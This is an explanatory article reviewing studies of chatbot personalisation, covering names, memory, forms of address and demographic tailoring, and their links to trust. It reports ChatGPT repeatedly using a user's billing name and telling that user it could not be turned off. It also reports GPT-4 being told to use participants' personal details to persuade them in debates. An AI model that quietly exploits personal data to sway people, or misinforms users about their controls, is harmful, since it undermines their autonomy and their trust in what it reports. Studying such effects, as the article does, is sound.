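Ability is harder to explain, because it went up and it also predicts trust. So why didn't trust go up too?

### Why people might use a chatbot more without trusting it more

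Part of the answer may be that an effect gets smaller as it passes from one step to the next, and a small effect is easy to miss. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. They are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores typically differ from the average.

Suppose personalisation raises perceived ability by 0.2 and anthropomorphism by 0.3, and leaves integrity alone. Suppose also that each extra unit of ability adds 0.3 to trust, each unit of anthropomorphism adds 0.1, and benevolence adds nothing. Then:

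change in trust = (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.09

Now suppose that people's intention to use the chatbot depends equally on trust and on how human it seems, with a weight of 0.5 for each:

change in intention = (0.5 × 0.09) + (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.20

If half of the 1,001 participants saw each version, a simple comparison would detect the change in rated ability about 89% of the time, the change in intention to use the chatbot about 87% of the time, and the change in trust only about 30% of the time. So an experiment of this size could easily find that people rate a chatbot as more able and want to use it more, but find no significant change in trust even if trust had risen slightly.

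Lalot and Bertram's result also puts a rough limit on how much trust could have risen. With about 500 people per version, any difference above 0.12 standard deviations would have been significant. Allowing for chance, the true increase is very probably below a quarter of a standard deviation. Names and memory may still have a small effect on trust, but a large one is unlikely, at least among people reading about a chatbot.

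The correlation between how able people thought Conversea was and how much they trusted it may have another explanation. Lalot and Bertram could randomly assign personalisation, but not how able the chatbot seemed. Someone who likes technology may rate every chatbot as able and also trust every chatbot, which would produce the correlation even if making a chatbot seem more able didn't increase trust. Lalot and Bertram measured people's general readiness to trust smart technology, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

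People can want to use a chatbot more without trusting it more. Lalot and Bertram found that anthropomorphism, not trust, explained why people were keener to use the personalised version. Someone might open the chatbot every evening just because they enjoy talking to something that seems like a person. People can also disclose more to a chatbot without trusting it more, just as they confide in good listeners whose advice they wouldn't take.

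The claim that personalisation raised intentions to use the chatbot is better supported than the claim that it did so by making the chatbot seem more human. Researchers test the second claim by checking how much of the difference in intentions between the two versions can be accounted for by how human people found the chatbot. But people who already want to use a chatbot may describe it in more human terms for that reason. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this can't explain the difference in intentions between versions, but it could still explain why people who found the chatbot more human also had higher intentions.

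Another experiment suggests that style has a limited effect on how trustworthy a chatbot seems. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes how participants read a moral dilemma and then a chatbot's answer, which either accepted causing harm for a greater benefit or refused to cause harm at all. Participants then rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. No single conversational cue was enough to guarantee trust, though the questionnaire asked about trustworthiness rather than trust.

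The main weakness of the Conversea experiment is that participants never talked to the chatbot and only read its exchanges with other users. Any name on the page was probably not their own, and the chatbot had no earlier conversation with them to remember. This could have made the effects too small, because people pay special attention to their own name and may be more touched when a chatbot remembers something they said themselves. It could also have made the effects too large, because someone reading a short transcript for a psychology study has little to look at except the features the researchers put there, whereas a user like Amina has a question she wants answered.

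### Experiments with working chatbots

Araujo and Bol (2023), in *From speaking like a person to being personal*, had 179 people interact repeatedly with a conversational agent that could personalise the conversation. They wanted to know how reactions change over time, because most earlier studies had looked at a single conversation. They measured trust, anthropomorphism, dialogue quality, perceived privacy risks, and how relevant and credible the information seemed. As well as intentions, they measured what people actually disclosed and whether they followed the agent's recommendations.

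Araujo and Bol concluded that the interplay between personalisation and repeated exposure matters, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a personalised agent and an ordinary one might get the same trust scores after one conversation, but the personalised one might score higher after three. Or people might be charmed by the personalised one at first, then get used to it, so that its early lead disappears. The paper's conclusion fits either pattern, so it doesn't by itself mean that personalised agents gain trust over time. The journal issued a corrigendum in 2025, which anyone using the detailed estimates should read alongside the paper.

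An experiment like this can answer a question that Lalot and Bertram's could not, but this one is much smaller. If Araujo and Bol had split 179 people evenly between two versions and compared them once, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. Measuring the same people several times makes it possible to detect somewhat smaller differences, but the experiment could still easily miss an effect the size of the one in the invented example above.

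The effect of personalisation is also harder to isolate when people talk to an agent more than once. An agent that learns from its user has little information to personalise with in the first conversation and much more in the third. If people react differently in the third, they may be responding to the extra personalisation, or they may just know the agent better.

*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023) comes closer to testing memory on its own. In a three-week experiment, 169 people talked to a chatbot about their flossing habits. One version never explicitly mentioned what they had told it before, another quoted their earlier words exactly, and a third paraphrased them. People found the quoting and paraphrasing versions more intelligent and engaging than the first, but exact quotation also raised privacy concerns.

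Perceived intelligence is close to the "ability" that Lalot and Bertram measured, so the flossing result suggests that memory could account for the higher ability ratings in the Conversea experiment even if the name had no effect. It doesn't prove this, because the two experiments used different chatbots, questions and people. People can also find a chatbot intelligent without trusting it.

People may respond better to a chatbot that asks relevant questions, even if it doesn't know their name or remember earlier conversations. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a review of research on chatbots' social characteristics, describes an experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues in which a chatbot showed people an image and asked them to describe it. The chatbot then asked either the same generic follow-up questions every time or a question related to what the person had just said. People rated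 the chatbot that asked relevant questions as more human and more engaging.

### New internet users and a farming bot

One small study did use people's own names in real conversations. *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021) describes a voice bot the researchers built to answer farming questions in Hindi. They tested it in India with five people who had little experience with technology and low text literacy: three maids, a gardener and a washerwoman. Each person tried four versions of the bot, in varying order.

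| Version | Greeting | Cartoon face | Uses the person's preferred name | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | Minimal | No | No | Male |
| Suraj | Friendly, and introduces itself | No | No | Male |
| Raju | Longer and friendly, and introduces itself | Yes | Yes | Male |
| Rani | Longer and friendly, and introduces itself | Yes | Yes | Female |

All four versions gave the same answer to the same question, so the personalised ones had no advantage in content.

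When participants compared the versions at the end, they liked Raju and Rani most. They said the personal greetings and cartoon faces made the bot feel more human and trustworthy. All five preferred Rani to Raju, mostly because they found the female voice more pleasant and easier to understand. Five people with no real preference would still all pick the same bot about one time in 16, so this result is not decisive.

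Participants also rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5 right after using it, and these ratings followed a different pattern. Whenever a bot failed to understand a question, the person gave it a low trust rating, regardless of version. People were visibly satisfied only when the bot understood them and answered correctly.

The rankings and ratings are consistent with each other. Someone rating a chatbot after having to ask it three times when to sow rice will judge it by that difficulty. Someone ranking four chatbots that all give the same facts about rice will look for differences between them, such as the face, the voice and the greeting. In everyday life, people like Amina usually use only one version of a chatbot, so the ratings are probably a better guide than the rankings to how much a name would matter to her.

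With only five people, neither result is firm. Aribandi and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and ask others to repeat it with more people. Participants also gave their answers aloud to the two students running the sessions, who had just shown them how to use the bot, so some may have wanted to be polite.

Portela and Granell-Canut (2017), in *A new friend in our Smartphone?*, used psychological questionnaires and interviews with 13 people to find out whether users could become emotionally engaged with a chatbot. According to *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, these participants saw more affection in the bot when it remembered their name or something they had said earlier.

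This finding is about the use of names or earlier statements, and 13 people are too few to show which of the two did more, though people often have this sort of result in mind when they say that using names makes chatbots better liked. Affection is closest to benevolence, which has the weakest connection with trust in Lalot and Bertram's results. Portela and Granell-Canut also found that participants' personal psychological background was critical to how they responded.

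Their bot also switched to a random topic when it couldn't understand someone or find an answer. *How should my chatbot interact?* reports that badly timed turns annoyed people and made them less emotionally engaged. A bot that remembers your name but changes the subject for no apparent reason gives you mixed evidence about whether it's paying attention.

### A survey of people who use chatbots for emotional support

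*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, finds a clear link between personalisation and trust, but it is a survey, not an experiment. The survey ran in November 2025 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and the analysis covers 1,343 people who had used AI chatbots for emotional support.

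Unlike the people who read Conversea's conversations, these participants had talked with chatbots themselves. They rated their agreement with statements about how personal, private, humanlike and biased the chatbots seemed, how much they trusted them, and what benefits they got from them. They also reported how often they used the chatbots. Amat-Lefort and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together, in which each perceived quality can affect use through trust or through perceived benefits.

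| Perceived quality | Link to trust | Link to perceived benefits | Combined link to use | Share of combined link that runs through trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.486 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 72% |
| Personalisation | 0.261 | 0.312 | 0.239 | 38% |
| Humanlikeness | 0.153 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 30% |
| Bias | −0.111 | −0.297 | −0.180 | 21% |

If two people give the same ratings for privacy, humanlikeness and bias, but one finds the chatbot one standard deviation more personal, the model predicts that person's trust will be 0.261 standard deviations higher.

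The last column comes from multiplying the links along each path. The link from trust to use is 0.348, and the link from perceived benefits to use is 0.476. For personalisation, the path through trust is 0.261 × 0.348 ≈ 0.091, and the path through benefits is 0.312 × 0.476 ≈ 0.149. The two paths add up to about 0.239, and the trust path makes up 38% of that.

People who find a chatbot personal also use it more, but in this model, finding it useful accounts for most of that link. By contrast, trust accounts for nearly three-quarters of the link between privacy and use. Lalot and Bertram also found that personalisation was connected with use mainly through something other than trust, but in their study it was anthropomorphism.

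Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether personalisation or trust came first, and the 0.261 can't be treated as the effect of making a chatbot more personal. Trust could lead to personalisation, because people who trust a chatbot will tell it more about their lives, which lets it give more personal answers. People who feel positive about chatbots may also agree with every nice statement about them. The estimated correlation between personalisation and trust is 0.75, which is high for two supposedly separate things, and the model gets 0.261 by dividing the overlap among several similar ratings.

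The sample also leaves out people who had never used a chatbot for emotional support, including anyone who distrusts chatbots too much to try.

More importantly, the survey wasn't about names. Amat-Lefort and colleagues define personalisation as fitting responses to a person's needs, preferences and interaction history. Someone could therefore give the highest rating for personalisation to a chatbot that never used their name, or a low rating to one that used it in every sentence.

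The link also differed between groups. It was 0.471 in France, Germany and the Netherlands, 0.312 in Italy and Spain, and only 0.124 in the UK and US, where it wasn't statistically significant. These comparisons were exploratory, and the three groups differ in much besides culture, including language and data protection law. Still, it would be risky to assume that a result from, say, a German-speaking sample holds for Amina in Leeds.

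Trust was also less closely linked to chatbot use in some groups than in others. Among people aged 45 and over, and among people without a college degree, trusting a chatbot was not significantly linked to using it more often, but perceived benefits were strongly linked to use in both groups. Amat-Lefort and colleagues interpret this to mean that people use chatbots, whether or not they trust them, because chatbots are available and don't judge. If that's right, a company can't assume that people who use its chatbot heavily trust it.

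### What else changes with the name

None of these studies isolates the name, and in some of them the name isn't there at all:

| Study | Type of evidence | What differed along with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Lalot and Bertram | Experiment with imagined conversations | References to earlier conversations |
| Araujo and Bol | Experiment with real, repeated conversations | They tested personalised conversation as a whole |
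| Aribandi and colleagues | Small comparison with real conversations | A cartoon face and a longer greeting |
| Portela and Granell-Canut | Questionnaires and interviews after real conversations | Memory of earlier statements |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | Survey of existing users | Names were not part of the definition |

Researchers have reasons to test names and memory together. A company that wants a personal chatbot will probably use both, and testing them together shows whether the combination works. But this is a problem when someone cites the experiment as evidence that using names builds trust, because it doesn't separate the effect of names from the effect of memory.

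The effect of using someone's name is especially likely to be confused with the effect of warmth, because it is hard to write a friendly greeting that doesn't also sound warmer in other ways. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which people felt more connected to chatbots that responded with warmth and empathy, seemingly because they felt understood. "Hello Amina, it's lovely to see you again!" might therefore do better than "Hello" because of the second half of the sentence rather than the name.

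*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, found that a more conversational, human style can also make a chatbot feel more like someone is there. The effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment. People may have become used to chatty chatbots since 2019, or the original experiment may have overestimated the effects. Either way, a result from several years ago that measured several features together may overstate their effect in a chatbot today.

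It isn't clear that making a chatbot friendlier makes people trust or rely on it more, either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how warmth affects people's reliance on chatbots when they look things up, only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth in their written answers, three favorably and four unfavorably. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor." Fifty participants said that they trust or distrust chatbots by default, and 31 of those were distrustful. Warmth could still have affected participants without their knowing it.

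### How to separate the name from the rest

The standard solution is a factorial experiment, in which researchers vary each feature independently and test every combination. Johanson and Ahn did this with their receptionist robot, using its smile and the student's name. For names and memory, it takes four versions of the chatbot. When Amina comes back after a week, it might begin in one of these ways:

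| | Doesn't mention last week | Mentions last week |
|---|---|---|
| **No name** | "Welcome back. Shall we talk about drinks?" | "Welcome back. You planned to halve the sugar in your tea. Shall we talk about drinks?" |
| **Name** | "Welcome back, Amina. Shall we talk about drinks?" | "Welcome back, Amina. You planned to halve the sugar in your tea. Shall we talk about drinks?" |

Call the average trust score in each group Y, with one digit for the name and one for the memory. Y₀₀ is the group that got neither, Y₁₀ got only the name, Y₀₁ got only the memory, and Y₁₁ got both. A bundled experiment has only Y₀₀ and Y₁₁, and the difference between them is made up of three parts:

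Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + [(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)]

An experiment that compares a chatbot with both features to one with neither cannot separate the effect of the name alone, the effect of memory alone, and the interaction, which is the extra effect of having both. Suppose trust is 3.0 without either feature and 3.5 with both. The result would be the same if the name caused the whole increase, if memory did, or if neither had any effect without the other.

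The interaction between using names and memory could help explain why people like hearing their name. If they like it because it shows that someone remembered them, the name should work better in a chatbot that also remembers other things, and the interaction should be positive. If they only want some sign of attention, either feature should be enough and adding the other should do little, so the interaction would be negative.

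To find the average effect of the name, researchers compare everyone who saw their name with everyone who didn't, whether or not the chatbot mentioned last week. They do the same for memory, so every participant counts towards both comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 in total, which is fewer than took part in Lalot and Bertram's main study. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes four times as many people, about 3,100, because an interaction is the difference between two differences. Detecting an average effect of 0.1 would also take about 3,100.

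A chatbot with memory can tell users that it remembers them, use what it remembers to give better answers, or do both. For example, it can tell Amina that it remembers her sweet tea, or it can just give her better advice about tea, in which case she may not know why the advice is more useful. An experiment could vary these separately as well, which would make eight versions. If the more useful answers accounted for most of the added trust, a chatbot could gain trust without showing that it knows its user.

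Researchers can easily add a user's name to a scripted chatbot's replies while keeping everything else the same. To do this with a language model, they would have to generate the reply first and add the name afterwards. They would also need to write all the versions with the same degree of warmth, and ask a separate group of people to check that the warmth matched.

Researchers should study real conversations over several sessions, and use questionnaires to measure perceived ability, benevolence and integrity separately from trust. But the most useful measure would be what people do with the answers. The chatbot could give some correct answers and some harmless wrong ones, with a button for checking each against a reliable source. Researchers could then see whether people addressed by name check less often, and whether they accept more of the wrong answers.

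## When being addressed by name is unwelcome

Most experiments that added the person's name found a small benefit or none. But some people dislike it when a chatbot uses their name, and the best-known complaints are about ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

In April 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that it was calling them by names they had never told it. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) collected reactions from social media. One developer called the behavior "insanely creepy" and was trying to work out how to turn it off. Another user called it "a weird invasion of privacy." A third found it annoying and odd, because ChatGPT would write that "Daniel" was working through a problem when ChatGPT itself was.

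NDTV reported that the cause was unclear, though some users suspected a recent change to ChatGPT's memory. On 10 April, OpenAI had started letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) provides some support for this suspicion. Willison, a software developer, got ChatGPT to print the summary of him that it received at the start of each chat. One line contained the name on his account and a note that he hadn't indicated what he preferred to be called.

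That explains how ChatGPT could have a name that the user never typed into a chat, but not why the name began to appear in replies, since a model can receive a name without using it. Willison also published his summary a month after the complaints, and it came from only one account. The memory change is the most likely cause, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

The complaints also don't show how common the reaction was. People who liked hearing their name, or didn't notice it, had little reason to post. A handful of angry posts could appear whether 1% or half of users disliked the change.

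In *Stop using my personal name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had started putting the name from their billing account into chats, code and documents. When the user asked how to stop this, ChatGPT addressed them by name again and told them they couldn't fully disable it.

This user had given OpenAI a name to pay a bill, so hearing it from the chatbot showed them that the company was using the information for something else. Although a name belongs at the end of a letter, ChatGPT also put it in places where it had no purpose, such as code, where someone has to find and delete it. And ChatGPT used the name so often that the user compared it to name-dropping. Repetition was also a problem in the Australian restaurant study, where using a customer's name in every sentence cancelled the gain in spending.

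The experimental evidence on names and intrusiveness is less clear. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, by Cox, Lee and Ooi, describes a 2021 experiment by Chen and colleagues with a chatbot that mentioned people's names, whether they had heart disease and how often they washed their hands. Some results suggested that people found this invasive, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether participants thought they were talking to a human or a chatbot. The experiment also combined names with health facts, which are probably more sensitive.

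### When a chatbot repeats what you said

People can also be uncomfortable when a chatbot brings up something they did tell it. Cox and colleagues tested this in their three-week experiment on flossing. In the second week, the chatbot asked people what made flossing difficult, and in the third it returned to their answers. If someone had written "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss", the quoting version repeated the sentence and the paraphrasing version said that their teeth hurt. The control version referred to the earlier discussion only in general terms.

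At the end, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the chatbot. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions had the same effect.

| What participants rated | Quoting, compared with control | Paraphrasing, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed engaged in the discussion | Better (p = 0.044) | Better (p = 0.002) |
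| Wasn't paying attention | Better (p = 0.016) | Better (p = 0.013) |
| Intelligent | Better (p = 0.030) | Better (p = 0.009) |
| Competent | No clear difference | Better (p = 0.033) |
| Would want to keep using it | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Was collecting too much personal information | Worse (p = 0.023) | No clear difference |
| Had invaded their privacy | Possibly worse (p = 0.068) | Possibly worse (p = 0.087) |

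The benefits are better established than the harm to privacy. Cox and colleagues asked six questions about privacy, and only one showed a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction for asking six questions would lower the threshold to about 0.8%, and that difference would no longer be significant. The paraphrasing chatbot's result for engagement would remain significant even under a stricter correction. Answers to most of the other privacy questions leaned in the same direction as the significant one, but they came from the same people, so they add only a little evidence.

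The discomfort was also mild. The average rating on every privacy question was below the midpoint, so people tended to disagree that the chatbot had harmed their privacy. People whose own words the chatbot repeated wrote answers about as long as everyone else's. They were being paid to finish, though, and someone using a chatbot voluntarily might leave.

Flossing isn't a very sensitive subject for most people, so the effect could be larger for money or illness. Cox and colleagues mention two earlier experiments that are consistent with this. In one, people disclosed less about their health after small talk with a chatbot that gave more relevant replies. In the other, people said they would rather share information with a factual financial chatbot than with a humanlike one. People may therefore not always tell a more personal chatbot more about themselves, even though those who read about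 the personalised Conversea said they would.

Cox and colleagues also interviewed 15 participants. One person first thought "oh shit, they record everything", and then that it was only dental hygiene. Another found it "unnerving" that the chatbot remembered. Both had agreed at the start to let the researchers store their answers. A third person had expected the chatbot to store what they wrote, compared it to keeping a diary, and wasn't bothered. Surprise seems to be part of the problem, and several people said their concern faded after the first time.

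Some people in the control group, whose chatbot never mentioned their earlier answers, said they held back because it didn't seem to be listening. After seeing all three versions, every interviewee ranked the control version last. Ten preferred paraphrasing because it felt more natural, and five preferred quotation. Some of those five thought of the chatbot as a tool and trusted their own words more than its summary of them.

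Cox and colleagues suggest that chatbots paraphrase what people did and quote what they planned to do. If Amina admits to missing her tablets twice, she may not want to read her exact words a week later. But if she wrote "I'll halve the sugar in my tea", seeing that sentence again might help her stick to her plan.

### What people consider relevant

The flossing chatbot had only a few possible answers, all about flossing. An assistant like ChatGPT may have information about someone's job, family, hobbies and health, and has to determine which of these matter for a particular request.

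Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used a language model to extract facts about users from real chat histories, then paired those facts with new requests. Three paid annotators and five language models judged whether each fact should affect the reply in any way. Each annotator said yes to about 20% of the facts, while the models said yes to between 40% and 60%.

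Only 37% of the facts that the most accurate model selected were facts that most annotators had also chosen. One smaller model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After Zhang and colleagues trained that model on the annotators' judgements, the share of its choices that annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%. Models can therefore learn to be more selective, but this one still made many choices that annotators disagreed with.

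Many of the extracted facts were also doubtful. The most common problem was drawing a broad conclusion from one event, such as deciding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. A chatbot could then ask Amina how her French is going when she only wanted a letter translated for a neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models only facts that the annotators had judged relevant, and asked for personalised replies. The annotators rated 54.6% of these replies as no better than generic ones. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, so the personalised replies had a slight advantage.

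The study provides less evidence on whether personalised replies are intrusive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that openings like "Given your interest in machine learning" can feel robotic or intrusive, but the annotators didn't rate intrusiveness. Their ratings differed by only 0.03 points between replies that mentioned a fact outright and replies that didn't.

More importantly, the annotators were reading about strangers. Someone might see nothing wrong with a reply that mentions a stranger's asthma but still be startled when a chatbot mentions their own.

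### First names, titles and the two forms of "you"

A user may like being addressed by name but dislike the form the chatbot uses. Amina might expect a clinic's chatbot to use her title and surname, and find her first name too familiar. Or she might find her title cold coming from a chatbot she talks to every day. The researchers who texted people with shoulder pain avoided this problem by using the form each person preferred.

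Many languages have a similar choice between an informal and a formal word for "you", such as *tu* and *vous* in French or *du* and *Sie* in German. A chatbot can easily leave out a user's name, but it is hard to converse without saying "you", so the chatbot's designers have to choose which form it uses.

Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022), in *The Terms of “You(s)”*, tested this with Mia, a prototype health chatbot from a Swiss insurance company. They recruited 136 French speakers and 148 German speakers in Switzerland and randomly assigned them to a version of Mia that used either the formal or the informal "you". Participants replied to Mia's opening messages by clicking buttons, so the rest of the wording was identical. They then rated Mia on 11 measures, including trust, privacy, usefulness and how likely they were to recommend it.

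Ollier and colleagues expected French speakers to prefer *vous*, the normal way to show respect to a stranger, and German speakers to prefer *du*, which people use more readily than *tu* and which implies less intimacy. Participants' stated preferences matched this, averaging 7.2 for French speakers and 4.7 for German speakers on a scale from 1 (informal) to 11 (formal).

But their ratings of Mia didn't follow the same pattern. Neither form did significantly better overall, nor did the form each language group said it preferred. The effect seemed to depend on language, age and gender together. The table shows how willingness to recommend Mia, on a ten-point scale, changed with every ten years of age.

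| Participants | Informal "you" (95% interval) | Formal "you" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −0.67 (−1.22 to −0.11) | 0.68 (0.12 to 1.23) |
| French-speaking men | 0.06 (−0.43 to 0.54) | −0.55 (−1.08 to −0.02) |
| German-speaking women | −0.27 (−0.75 to 0.21) | 0.14 (−0.37 to 0.64) |
| German-speaking men | −0.69 (−1.25 to −0.12) | 0.21 (−0.23 to 0.65) |

Younger French-speaking women rated Mia higher when it used *tu*, and older ones when it used *vous*. French-speaking men showed the opposite pattern. The older German speakers were, the less they liked *du*, especially among men, but age made little difference to their ratings of *Sie*.

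Ollier and colleagues' experiment isn't strong enough to support their conclusion that designers should fit the form of address to the user's demographic profile. They split 284 people by language, gender and form of address, which left about 35 in each group, and then looked for an effect of age within each group. According to their table, French-speaking women's preference between the two forms would shift by more than five points on a ten-point scale between ages 25 and 65. That is a very large effect for one pronoun in a few opening messages, and small studies often overestimate effects.

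Nine of the 11 measures showed the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who trusted Mia also tended to recommend it and find it useful. Only one of the significant comparisons between individual groups was between people of the same language and gender who saw different forms of address. It concerned French-speaking women's willingness to recommend Mia. The others were between groups that differed in language, gender or both, such as French-speaking women who saw *vous* and German-speaking men who saw *du*.

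The result for older German-speaking men is the most believable because it fits earlier research on people. Older German speakers can find *du* from a stranger provocative if they haven't agreed to it. The opposite patterns for French-speaking men and women are harder to explain, and a larger experiment should confirm them before anyone designs a chatbot around them.

### Would consent, relevance and control solve the problem?

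A designer could reply that most of this discomfort is avoidable if the chatbot uses a name only when the user has offered it for that purpose, mentions personal facts only where they help, and lets users easily turn both off. These rules would probably have prevented many of the complaints in April 2025.

Users need to consent to how the chatbot will use their information, as well as to its storage. Cox and colleagues' participants had agreed to storage, but some were still unprepared to have their own words repeated to them. Asking "What should I call you?" is better because the user can see what the answer is for. It also lets Amina choose between her first name and her title. Ollier and colleagues' results raise some doubt about asking, since older French-speaking men said they preferred *vous* but rated the chatbot Mia higher when it used *tu*. Those ratings are uncertain, though, so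 asking is still safer than guessing from someone's age and gender.

If chatbots used only relevant personal facts, they would rarely use people's names. Zhang and colleagues' annotators counted a fact as relevant only if the reply would be different without it. Amina's sweet tea is relevant when she asks about her diet, but her name almost never is, because the right advice about rice is the same whatever she is called. A designer who wants the chatbot to greet her by name has to justify the greeting on other grounds, perhaps that it makes the chatbot seem kinder.

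A chatbot can get things wrong even when the user has consented to its use of personal information and that information is relevant. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), the writer asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered. The picture included a wedding ring, although the writer was no longer married. Marital status was arguably relevant to a portrait, but the information was out of date. Correct information can hurt too. The article recalls that Facebook's automatically generated "Year in Review" showed the blogger Eric Meyer smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died.

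Users have gained more control since the complaints, at least in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, "Reference chat history" is the setting that lets ChatGPT use the account name, and users can turn it off. They can also tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, or start a temporary chat without personalisation. Custom instructions apply to every chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, so someone could use them to ask not to be called by name. The University of Illinois' *ChatGPT, Change Display Name* (2026) explains how to change the name on the account.

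These controls have limits. Turning off "Reference chat history" stops ChatGPT from using past chats to improve its answers, so Amina would have to explain her sweet tea again. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original chat or file. OpenAI also acknowledges that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers is incomplete, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that influenced the reply.

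Willison objected that the 2025 change took away control he already had. Before the change, he could read a list of the notes ChatGPT had saved and delete any he didn't want. Afterwards, ChatGPT used a summary that it wrote itself. He noticed only when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and the result included a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives.

Anthropic initially gave users more control over when Claude used past chats. In September 2025, according to a description quoted by Willison, Claude started each conversation without a profile of the user and searched old chats only when the user asked. Claude can now also store memories.

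A setting also doesn't help people who don't know about it. The forum user looked for one and couldn't find it, and asking ChatGPT gave neither that user nor Willison useful help. Most people will look for a setting only after the chatbot has used their name in a way they dislike. A chatbot can avoid this by asking in the first conversation what to call them, and accepting "nothing" as an answer.

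## Whether messages tailored to demographics persuade more

People can more easily object to a chatbot using their name, which they can see, than to one using their age, gender or politics to choose its arguments without telling them. Political campaigns have long done something similar with leaflets and online adverts, and call it microtargeting. For example, a campaign for cheaper buses might write to a grandmother about visiting her grandchildren and to a student about getting home at night.

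Language models seemed likely to make microtargeting more powerful, but Jones and Bergen (2024) expected this to matter only to the extent that personalised messages persuade better than generic ones. Their review of research on AI and persuasion, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, points out that a model's output is very sensitive to the text it receives, so adding a few facts about the reader can produce a different argument for each person at almost no cost. A chatbot can also ask for facts it doesn't have. However, some studies of ordinary political advertising had found little benefit from personalisation. Messages that sway one group often sway other groups about as much.

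### Debates with GPT-4

In the best-known experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States each debate an anonymous opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-4 (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). In half of the debates, the opponent could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

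Each debate lasted about ten minutes, on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, argued for a randomly assigned side, and then rated their agreement again. Salvi and colleagues measured how close participants ended up to their opponent's side.

When GPT-4 had access to their personal details, people who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated another human. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported a figure of 81.7% from 820 participants.

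Both figures compare an AI that had the details with a human who didn't, so they combine the effect of tailoring with the many other differences between GPT-4 and a human debater. For example, GPT-4 wrote in a more logical and analytical style, while people told more stories and offered their opponents more support.

An increase in odds is also hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a probability. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human end up on the human's side. (The 30% is an assumption, not a result from the experiment.) The odds are then 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives:

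0.43 × 1.812 ≈ 0.78

0.78 ÷ (1 + 0.78) ≈ 44%

If 30 in 100 people sided with a human opponent, 44 would side with GPT-4, a relative increase of 46%. If only 10 in 100 sided with the human, the same odds ratio would mean 17 sided with GPT-4.

The table does the same for each type of opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with the first row (95% interval) | People who end up on the opponent's side, assuming 30% in the first row |
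|---|---|---|
| Human without the details | – | 30% |
| Human with the details | −15.7% (−42.2% to 23.0%) | 27% |
| GPT-4 without the details | +21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%) | 34% |
| GPT-4 with the details | +81.2% (26.0% to 160.7%) | 44% |

Leaving out ties, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with participants' personal details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This restates their main result, an odds ratio of 1.812, as a percentage (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). Two equally persuasive debaters would each score 50%.

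The effect of tailoring is the difference between the last two rows. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that it was statistically significant (p = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal details strongly outperformed GPT-4 without them, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the details raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). On the assumed baseline, this would take GPT-4 from 34% to 44%, but the true figure could be anywhere from just under 34% to about 54%. The researchers now advise caution about crediting the result to personalisation rather than to GPT-4's general ability to persuade.

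Even after the correction, the best estimate is still that tailoring has a fairly large benefit, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. With 150 debates for each type of opponent, tailoring alone would have had to raise the odds by about 84% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

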